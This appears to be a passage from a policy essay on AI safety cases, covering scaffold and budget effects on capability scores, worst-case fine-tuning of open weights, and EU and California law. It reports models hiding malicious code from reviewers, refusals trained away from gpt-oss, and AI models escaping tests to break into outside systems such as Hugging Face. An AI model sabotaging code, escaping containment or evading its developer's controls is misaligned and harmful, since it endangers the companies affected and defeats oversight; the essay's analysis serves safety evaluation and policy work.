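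A safety manual reduces this difficulty because the supplier doesn't have to list every use. The supplier states the conditions under which its claim holds, and the customer checks whether they apply. Conditions for a language model would still be hard to write. Few customers could use the agent as intended if the developer required a person to check every output, but requiring only "appropriate oversight" would help RobotCorp no more than Google DeepMind's case did.

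Secrecy is another obstacle, because a thorough account of how a model fails could reveal to competitors how the developer trained it and could help attackers. For example, RobotCorp would want to know which kinds of malicious code the model can slip past a reviewer, but someone planning to sabotage RobotCorp could use the same information. A developer could share the details only with vetted customers, but small companies might then get nothing, and a vetted customer could still leak them.

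These objections apply mostly to detailed information about failures and attacks. They are much weaker for other information a customer needs, such as exactly which version of a model the developer tested.

### What a component case would have to promise

Barrett and colleagues ask developers for three things: the conditions under which the component claim holds, an analysis of how the model can fail or be attacked, and test results that customers can use to decide how capable an adversary to plan for. The results should apply to an identified configuration. For RobotCorp, a useful component case would need to contain at least the following:

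| Promise from the developer | What RobotCorp could do with it |
|---|---|
| The claim covers a named version, and customers get notice before it changes | Suspend merge rights and test the agent again |
| The conditions of use are specific enough to check | Set the agent's permissions and decide who reviews its code |
| Known failures come with estimates of how often they happen | Decide which checks it needs and how reliable they must be |
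| Tests show how well the model can hide harmful changes in code | Set a realistic standard for the planted attacks |
| Any claim of safety states how much harm it allows | Compare that with its own limit of $10 million |

The promise of advance notice goes slightly beyond what Barrett and colleagues request, but RobotCorp's rule about merge rights would not work without it.

Estimates of failure rates may be more useful to customers than a general verdict that the model is safe. RobotCorp cannot use a claim about billion-dollar disasters to support one about a worker's injury. But if it knew how often the model wrote a certain kind of dangerous code, it could combine that figure with the measured performance of its own checks and robots. A company making office software could use the same figure and reasonably decide it needed far fewer protections.

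Such a figure would still depend on how the developer ran its tests. A model might rarely write dangerous code in the developer's scaffold but do so more often in RobotCorp's, where it has different tools and a much larger codebase. The developer would have to describe its test set-up in enough detail for RobotCorp to repeat some of the tests on its own agent.

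## Whether a scaffold is part of the system or part of the test

RobotCorp treats its coding agent's scaffold as part of the system it assures, while Goemans and colleagues treat scaffolds as part of the test in their cyber template, so the resulting claims have very different strength.

Let $f(M,s,b)$ be the score of model $M$ on a set of test tasks, in scaffold $s$, with a budget of $b$ tokens per attempt. Let $T$ be the score at which the developer would call the model dangerous. If the scaffold is part of the system, the developer claims only that

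$$f(M,s_0,b_0)<T$$

for the scaffold $s_0$ and budget $b_0$ it actually uses. If the scaffold is part of the test, the claim becomes

$$\max_{s\in S,\; b\le B} f(M,s,b)<T$$

where $S$ is every scaffold anyone might use while the safety case is in force, and $B$ is the largest budget an attacker could afford. Testers can check the configuration claim directly, but it lapses when the scaffold or budget changes. They can't fully check the bare-model claim, because some of the scaffolds in $S$ don't exist yet. They have to measure a few and leave a margin for the rest.

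People who run AI leaderboards face the same choice. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues advise them to test with only the scaffold people will use in deployment if they want to predict performance there, and to try several scaffolds and take the best result if they want to measure a model's maximum capability. A safety case might need either measurement, and the choice matters only if scaffolds make a big difference to performance.

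### What a different scaffold does to the score

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 139 questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Each model attempted every question three times in each of three scaffolds. The simplest was ReAct, a loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. The second had the model write a complete plan before starting, and the third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater.

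On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with the ReAct scaffold and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. GPT-5.5's scores differed by only 6 points between its best and worst scaffolds. Opus, the most capable Anthropic model in the study, had the largest gap, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds.

The 28-point gap excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting those runs as wrong answers halves the gap. ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, so how the scaffolds organised the work may not explain the whole gap. The difference in tools is a weakness in a study of agent design, but it matters less for a safety case, since an attacker can change the tools too.

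METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares METR's own general-purpose scaffolds with the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their models. It found almost no gap in the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of samples, and GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's scaffold in only 14.5%. METR notes that people mostly use these products interactively and check in on the work, whereas its tests ran unattended.

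Most other results fall in between:

- Switching scaffolds changes GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*.
- Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models on 50 command-line tasks in three open-source scaffolds. Success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points, but the tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times.
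- In the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), two weeks of work on a scaffold raised one leading model's success rate on cyber tasks by 9.8 points. The improved scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens.

A scaffold that barely changes the score can therefore still make a large difference to an attacker without much money.

### What a bigger budget does

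McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, kept one simple scaffold and gave six models far more tokens than usual. The models could submit many answers to the same task, and in half the runs they learned whether each answer was right. The gains are averages across the models:

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
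|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two tests varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The software gains are small because evaluators already use large budgets. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved software results by about 25%. Extra tokens hardly helped on HealthBench.

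Cyber tasks are among the most sensitive to token budget. All ten models that AISI ran on its hacking puzzles were still improving at 50 million tokens, so the tests didn't reach their limits. When the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of task that the leading models could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to 14. Larger budgets may not help with all security work. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), they raised scores on hacking puzzles but didn't meaningfully improve results on a defensive task.

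These budgets are also affordable. In the AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and none cost more than $60. The data analyst in the cyber template has $1,000, enough for about 100 such attempts.

### Is the gap closing?

The Trends Report has some evidence that the choice of scaffold is starting to matter less. On SWE-bench, the best outside scaffolds improved on a minimal one by almost 40% in late 2024, but the gap has since shown signs of closing. AISI warns that this may be because scores are nearing the benchmark's maximum, or because people have not yet built good scaffolds for the newest models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) raises another problem, describing the Verified version as increasingly contaminated, meaning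 that models may have seen its problems or answers in training.

METR's result suggests that a simple loop is now enough for a lot of software work. But Starace's largest gap is for a recent and very capable model, and AISI found that newer models benefit more from a large budget than older ones. Gundlach and colleagues say their data cannot show how scaffolds have changed. The evidence is too mixed for a developer to assume that the gap will shrink during the life of a safety case.

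Outsiders have also used scaffolds to improve models' scores after release. In November 2025 the company Poetiq announced a scaffold that later scored 54% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. ARC Prize, which runs the test, lists the underlying model as Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Google's own Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 45% and cost $77.16 per puzzle, compared with $30.57 for Poetiq's system, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025). Imbue (2026), another AI company, reported that its scaffold multiplied Kimi K2.5's score on the public version of the test by 2.8 and Gemini 3 Flash's by 1.8. The scaffold repeatedly modifies candidate programs and favours the best ones.

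### How large a margin?

CORE-Bench, a harmless test of whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data, can provide real numbers for a worked example. Its creators had decided to introduce a second, private set of papers once agents passed 80%. Suppose instead that 80% were a danger threshold and that a developer had to write a safety case for Claude Opus 4.5.

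Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench in the benchmark creators' standard scaffold, CORE-Agent, a score that looks comfortably safe. About a week after they published that result, according to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran the same model in a scaffold based on Claude Code, and it scored 78%. He also found grading errors, and the score rose to 95% when the creators corrected them.

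A bare-model claim based on the first score would have needed a margin of 36 points to cover the new scaffold, and 53 points to cover the grading errors as well. With the threshold at 80%, the model would have had to score below about 27% at the start. The actual margin of 38 points was just enough for the scaffold alone. (Better grading might have raised the 42% too, so the scaffold's exact share of the total is uncertain.)

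The developer would have struggled to choose the right margin in advance. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page has results for three older Claude models in the same two scaffolds:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% | −8.9 |
| Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 46.7% | +13.3 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 62.2% | +17.8 |
| Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% | +35.6 |

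Even a margin equal to the largest gain among the older models would have been only half the size needed for Opus 4.5.

Subtracting a fixed number of points also doesn't work for a low threshold. If the threshold were 20%, subtracting 36 points would leave a negative number, and no model could pass. A developer could use odds instead. The new scaffold raised Opus 4.5's odds of success from 0.73 to 3.5, or about 4.8 times. If scaffolds had the same effect on odds at every level, a model would have to score below about 5% with the old scaffold to stay under a 20% threshold with the new one. Nobody has established that the effect is constant, but this rule at least produces a usable limit.

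By contrast, a configuration claim, such as the claim that Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent scores below 80%, would not have lapsed when Carlini ran his test, because CORE-Agent had not changed. A company that used only CORE-Agent could have carried on. To switch to Claude Code, it would have had to retest, and would have found the higher score before relying on the new agent. But the claim would have been useless to anyone worried about customers with API access, who can choose their own scaffolds. Grading errors could also have made it wrong.

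Claude Code was already available, so this gap didn't depend on a future invention. The developer could have found it by testing the model in its own product, which would have been much better than discovering afterwards that the margin was too small.

### What the remedies leave uncovered

Conservative thresholds work only if past gains reliably predict future ones, and the CORE-Bench results show that they can be a poor guide. A very large margin would be safer, but it would rule out bare-model claims for many harmless models.

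METR has expressed a margin in words rather than as a number of points. After evaluating GPT-5, it concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create certain risks, including risks from automated AI research. It later judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fitted this description, partly because there were no risk-critical changes to its architecture, its training incentives or what it could use. These conditions are easier to check than a margin in points. But METR's estimate of the task length the model could handle still ranged from 75 to 350 minutes, so the model's abilities were considerably uncertain even before accounting for better scaffolds.

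Monitoring public rankings helps only if the rankings let scaffolds vary. The programmer Simon Willison notes that one SWE-bench ranking uses the same system prompt for every model, which makes for a fair comparison of models but doesn't measure the quality of different scaffolds. ARC Prize reports outside systems like Poetiq's separately from commercial models, so a developer could learn about a large gain from a scaffold. But the developer would have to guess how a gain on abstract puzzles would carry over to cyberattacks, and it still wouldn't see private scaffolds.

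An expiry date limits how long people can rely on a claim that has become false, but it can't make anyone notice the change sooner. Even a one-month limit would have been too long for the CORE-Bench result.

Retesting after a change suits the configuration claim best. Epoch AI did this in February 2026, when it upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits. It re-evaluated key models and found significantly better performance. The change log in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also lists smaller changes that Epoch did not expect to affect existing scores, so someone still has to judge which changes need a retest. A developer can also only retest after changes it knows about.

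Since no remedy covers everything, the choice should depend on who controls the scaffold. If attackers can supply their own, through API access or downloaded weights, the scaffold has to be part of the test. It can be part of the system when the developer runs the agent, as long as the agent can't change it. An agent that can write code and call other models might be able to build itself a new scaffold, in which case even an internal safety case would need the broader claim.

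### A measurement that would settle it

For a particular risk, the developer could keep the model fixed and run it on harmless proxy tasks in several scaffolds, including its own product and the best public ones. It would raise the budget until the model stopped solving new tasks. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" this way. If scores kept rising, the developer would have to raise the budget at least to the level available to the attacker in its risk model.

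If the best score reached the threshold, the bare-model claim would be false. If it fell short, the gap would be the margin for future scaffolds. To find out whether that margin was enough, the developer would need to retest the unchanged model every few months in the newest scaffolds and record how much its best score rose. It could start with older models, since outsiders have had more time to raise their scores.

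Suppose a model's best score is 30%, the threshold is 60%, and the safety case is meant to last six months. If the best scores of several comparable models had never risen by more than 10 points in six months, the developer could reasonably make a claim about the bare model. If one of those scores had risen by 35 points, the developer could defend only a claim about its own configuration, and would need safeguards for everyone who could choose a different one.

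## Who answers for use beyond the developer's control

A developer can protect against people who choose their own scaffolds only while it keeps some control over the model. The amount of control depends on how the developer supplies the model.

### Hosting, fine-tuning and downloads

When a developer hosts a model, the weights stay on its servers and every request goes through those servers. The developer can monitor users, restrict them, or withdraw the model. The software firm with the coding agent uses a hosted model.

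A developer may also let customers fine-tune a model through its own service, where the customer submits training examples and the developer trains and hosts a private version. The developer can still screen the examples, test the new version and shut it down, but its safety case doesn't cover the new weights. Screening is also difficult. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that training a model in harmless subjects such as general science or cybersecurity could make it more dangerous as a by-product. A file of ordinary security exercises would probably pass a check for harmful content.

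Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of these things. It can release a safer version, but it can't make anyone switch.

| Claim | Hosted model | Fine-tuned on the developer's service | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do the harm, even without safeguards | Holds if elicitation was good enough | Holds if the tests covered the fine-tuning on offer | Holds if the tests covered any fine-tuning an attacker could afford |
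| The model with its safeguards is safe | Holds wherever the safeguards run | Classifiers and bans still work, but refusals need new tests | Fails |
| Everything the developer deploys is safe | Covers every instance | Covers the customer's version too | Copies are outside the macrosystem, but harm they cause still counts |
| The company's activities pose little risk | The company can respond as use changes | The company can respond as use changes | Covers the decision to release, which the company cannot reverse |
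| A customer's application is safe | Holds until the developer changes the model | Holds until the developer changes the model | Holds while the customer keeps the same copy |

Claims about a model's role inside the company are missing from the table because they mostly don't depend on what outsiders do with it.

Downloading the model makes the customer's claim easier to support because a customer with its own copy, unlike RobotCorp, knows which version it is running and can test it for as long as it likes. The drawback is that nobody else will repair that copy.

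### What a downloaded model brings with it

A downloaded model comes without the developer's classifiers, monitoring or account bans, and people can train away its refusals. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI did this to the company's open-weight model, gpt-oss, with extra reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. The model then refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities.

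Developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated possible harm by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues consider this a key flaw, because a determined attacker doesn't have to use the released version. A safety case for open weights therefore has to leave out the safeguards and cover the versions other people could make. In the notation used for scaffolds, the claim becomes

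$$\max_{M'\in V(M,c)}\;\max_{s\in S,\;b\le B} f(M',s,b)<T$$

where $V(M,c)$ is every version someone could make from model $M$ with a training budget of $c$, including $M$ itself. As with scaffolds, testers can only try a few of these versions and leave a margin for the rest.

Keeping dangerous material out of the training data is one safeguard that can still work after people download a model. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological knowledge out of gpt-oss's data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. But gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that reduction, so cutting the biology data seems to have achieved little in this case.

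A developer can stop serving a hosted model when its safety case expires, but it can't withdraw open weights that others have already copied. Those copies will still be in use when attackers have better scaffolds and cheaper training, so the developer has to leave a safety margin for attack methods that may be years away.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the most dangerous version it could. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach the "High" level in biology and chemistry or in cyber, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

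Wallace and colleagues assumed a skilled attacker who had several million dollars to spend on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained one version for biology, using a web browser and specialist data, and another for hacking, using 264 security puzzles. They compared both with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below High. They also compared the biology version with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

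Fine-tuning made a clear difference in biology. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the approximate score of human experts. The fine-tuned version was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On OpenAI's own tests, it beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On four outside tests run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

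Fine-tuning barely improved the model's performance on cyber tasks. The released model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly or giving up too early. Every version scored below o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that reaching a 75% success rate on professional-level puzzles would take 367 attempts per puzzle. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws could perhaps make that many attempts, but doing so on a live system would risk alerting its defenders.

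OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either area, even with robust fine-tuning. OpenAI also found that another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues say the release might add a small amount of biological capability, and that their results contributed to the decision to release the model.

This is much stronger evidence than a refusal rate, but it has weaknesses, most of which the paper acknowledges. The scaffolds were simple, and the training sets were small and had no examples of previously unknown software flaws. The testers also didn't do further pre-training on the filtered biology material. An attacker might therefore do better than OpenAI did, which weakens the answer to the first question. That answer also depends on o3 being below High, and OpenAI had already begun treating another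 product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

The comparison with other open models was also uneven, but this strengthens OpenAI's answer to the second question. The testers did not fine-tune the rival models or give them the same tools as gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated the rivals' worst-case capabilities. If the rivals still came close to gpt-oss, its release probably added less than the scores suggest.

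A more basic objection is that small increases add up. If each new open model scores 3 points above the last, the best one is 30 points better after ten releases. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say developers should also consider absolute risk.

### The model and the system in EU law

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between a general-purpose model and an AI system. Under recital 97, a model is an essential component of a system but becomes a system only when further components, such as a user interface, are added. The European Commission says that an AI agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as a system. The chat product and the coding agent are therefore both systems built on the same model. The model provider's duties continue after someone builds the model into a system.

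The Act's strictest duties for models apply to those with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for providers to meet these duties. Its safety chapter covers only models, but providers that sign it agree to consider the software and computing power they can reasonably foresee people using with a model.

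Before release, a signatory sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report. This is close to a safety case, because it must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would stop holding. On use by others, it must also cover:

- how people have used the model and how the provider expects them to use it;
- the provider's assumptions and uncertainties about how people will build the model into systems;
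- the versions on offer or in use, and how their safeguards and risks differ;
- how the risk with safeguards compares with the risk from the fully elicited model.

The provider must update the report if its justification no longer holds, for example because people have started using the model differently or giving it new tools. The provider must also describe in detail how others have built the model into their systems, but only as far as it knows.

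The Code mainly treats scaffolds as part of the test. Evaluators must elicit at least as much capability from the model as the relevant attackers could, and must also match the scaffolds and tools expected in use. "Model" usually means all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones with few or no safeguards. The definition does not specify whether this includes versions made by outsiders. But safeguards must withstand attacks such as hostile fine-tuning, taking into account how the provider releases the model, so a provider that releases open weights could hardly ignore outsiders' versions.

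The person who makes the new version usually has few duties under these rules. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with $3\times10^{25}$ operations, that means more than $10^{25}$, which is enough for a model to be presumed to pose systemic risk. Removing a model's refusals would almost certainly take far less compute. According to the FAQ, even a new provider above the limit need only document its own changes and training data.

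Open-source models with systemic risk get no exemption, so a major open-weight model released in 2026 could have a Model Report. The public may never have seen that report, because signatories have to publish only a summary, and only where it is needed to assess or reduce the risk. Outside tests, such as AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, can't fully replace the report because AISI wasn't trying to find the worst an attacker could do.

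The Commission set 2 August 2026 as the date it would start enforcing the duties on model providers, including through fines. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) adds that enforcement can include demanding access to a model or recalling it. A recall would do little about weights that people had already downloaded. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* records that a 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems and gave the AI Office new enforcement powers. For now, the Act therefore places more of the burden on model suppliers than on those who build models into high-risk applications.

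### California's SB 53

California's law focuses on the developer. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. A developer "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which covers hosting, fine-tuning and open weights.

Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new model that states the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and regularly send summaries of any assessments of such risk from internal use to the state. The law does not require developers to argue that the model is safe. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model seems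 to become a frontier developer only if it uses enough computing power of its own.

Two exclusions from "catastrophic risk" affect how much downstream use the developer must consider. Harm from a model combined with other software does not count if the model did not materially contribute to it. Information does not count if people can already get it in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot use the second exclusion just because a rival's model gives the same answers. OpenAI made that kind of comparison in its second question about gpt-oss.

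California was still putting the law into practice a year after it passed. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report from November, says the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, but that California still needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. In *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), Moses points out that no Californian law sets a safety standard a frontier model must meet before release. In September the governor asked for recommendations, due in mid-November, on compulsory independent checks and wider incident reporting.

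Congress might also change where the line falls. In June 2026, ArcaMax reported on a draft federal bill that would, for three years, override state laws on developing AI models but leave in place those on their use or deployment. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it harmful on balance because it would override so many state laws. Under such a law, whether a state could require testing before a model's release would depend on whether that duty counted as regulating development or deployment.

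### Who should have the duty?

One view is that developers should answer for any use they can reasonably foresee. Only the developer can test the model thoroughly before release, retrain it, or decide not to release it. Criminals who misuse the model will not write a safety case for that use. Fixing a hosted model once also protects every customer.

The opposing view puts the duty on whoever chooses the use, because only they know its context. The safety engineers argue that the risk depends on that context. Supporters of this view can also object that almost any use of a general-purpose model is foreseeable in some sense, so a broad duty might lead developers to restrict useful models or stop publishing weights. The Commission defends its high threshold for modifiers on similar grounds, saying the threshold lets most developers build on existing models without excessive regulation.

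The disagreement arises partly because people have different harms in mind. The developer is usually best placed to prevent a model from helping with weapons, and the customer is usually best placed to prevent accidents within its own application. For those accidents, the developer's main duty should be to tell customers what they need to know, as in a component safety case.

Open weights are the hardest case because the developer's control ends with the release. It seems fair to make the developer answer for modifications it could have tested beforehand, but not to expect it to supervise them afterwards. Someone else, such as a company that hosts the modified version, may still be able to supervise them.

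### Uses that fall between the two

If someone downloads a model, removes its refusals and publishes the result, the original developer cannot withdraw the modified version. Under the Commission's guidelines, the person who modified it does not count as a provider, because the change took too little computing power. Whoever downloads it next may be an individual with no safety team. Wallace and colleagues note that "uncensored" versions of many open models are already public.

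Testing before release is another gap, and the break-ins by Claude models described earlier happened during tests. Under SB 53, giving a model to an outside party mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 100*, leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The EU's Code covers risks during development, but only for companies that sign it.

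OpenAI's models also escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Afterwards OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law had not applied to the incident. This can happen because a break-in that injures nobody and does less than a billion dollars in damage generally counts as a critical safety incident under the law only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, and did so in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

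Nobody has good figures for how much harm arises in these gaps. From January 2027, California will produce yearly summaries of the incidents it reviews, but they will be anonymized and aggregated. The reporting form must record whether an incident involved internal use, and it could also record how the user got the model and whether anyone had modified it. The Code's incident reports already cover the chain of events and any safeguards that failed, and signatories must tell downstream companies and users how to report incidents.

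Incident counts would mean little without data on use. For example, if downloaded models hypothetically accounted for 5% of all use and 20% of reported incidents, their incident rate would be nearly five times that of other models. The true gap could be wider, because investigators can use a hosted model's logs to help link it to an attack, while a private copy may leave no logs. Companies that host open models could supply some of the missing usage data, and researchers could estimate more from download counts.

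Shared test results would help show whether developers' worst-case estimates are accurate. Researchers could run the most popular modified versions of an open model on the same tests as the original. They could also repeat OpenAI's gpt-oss experiment with the scaffolds and training methods of late 2026. If the model still fell short of High, that would be good evidence that the 2025 test left enough margin. If it reached High, other developers would learn roughly how much more margin to allow before releasing their own weights.
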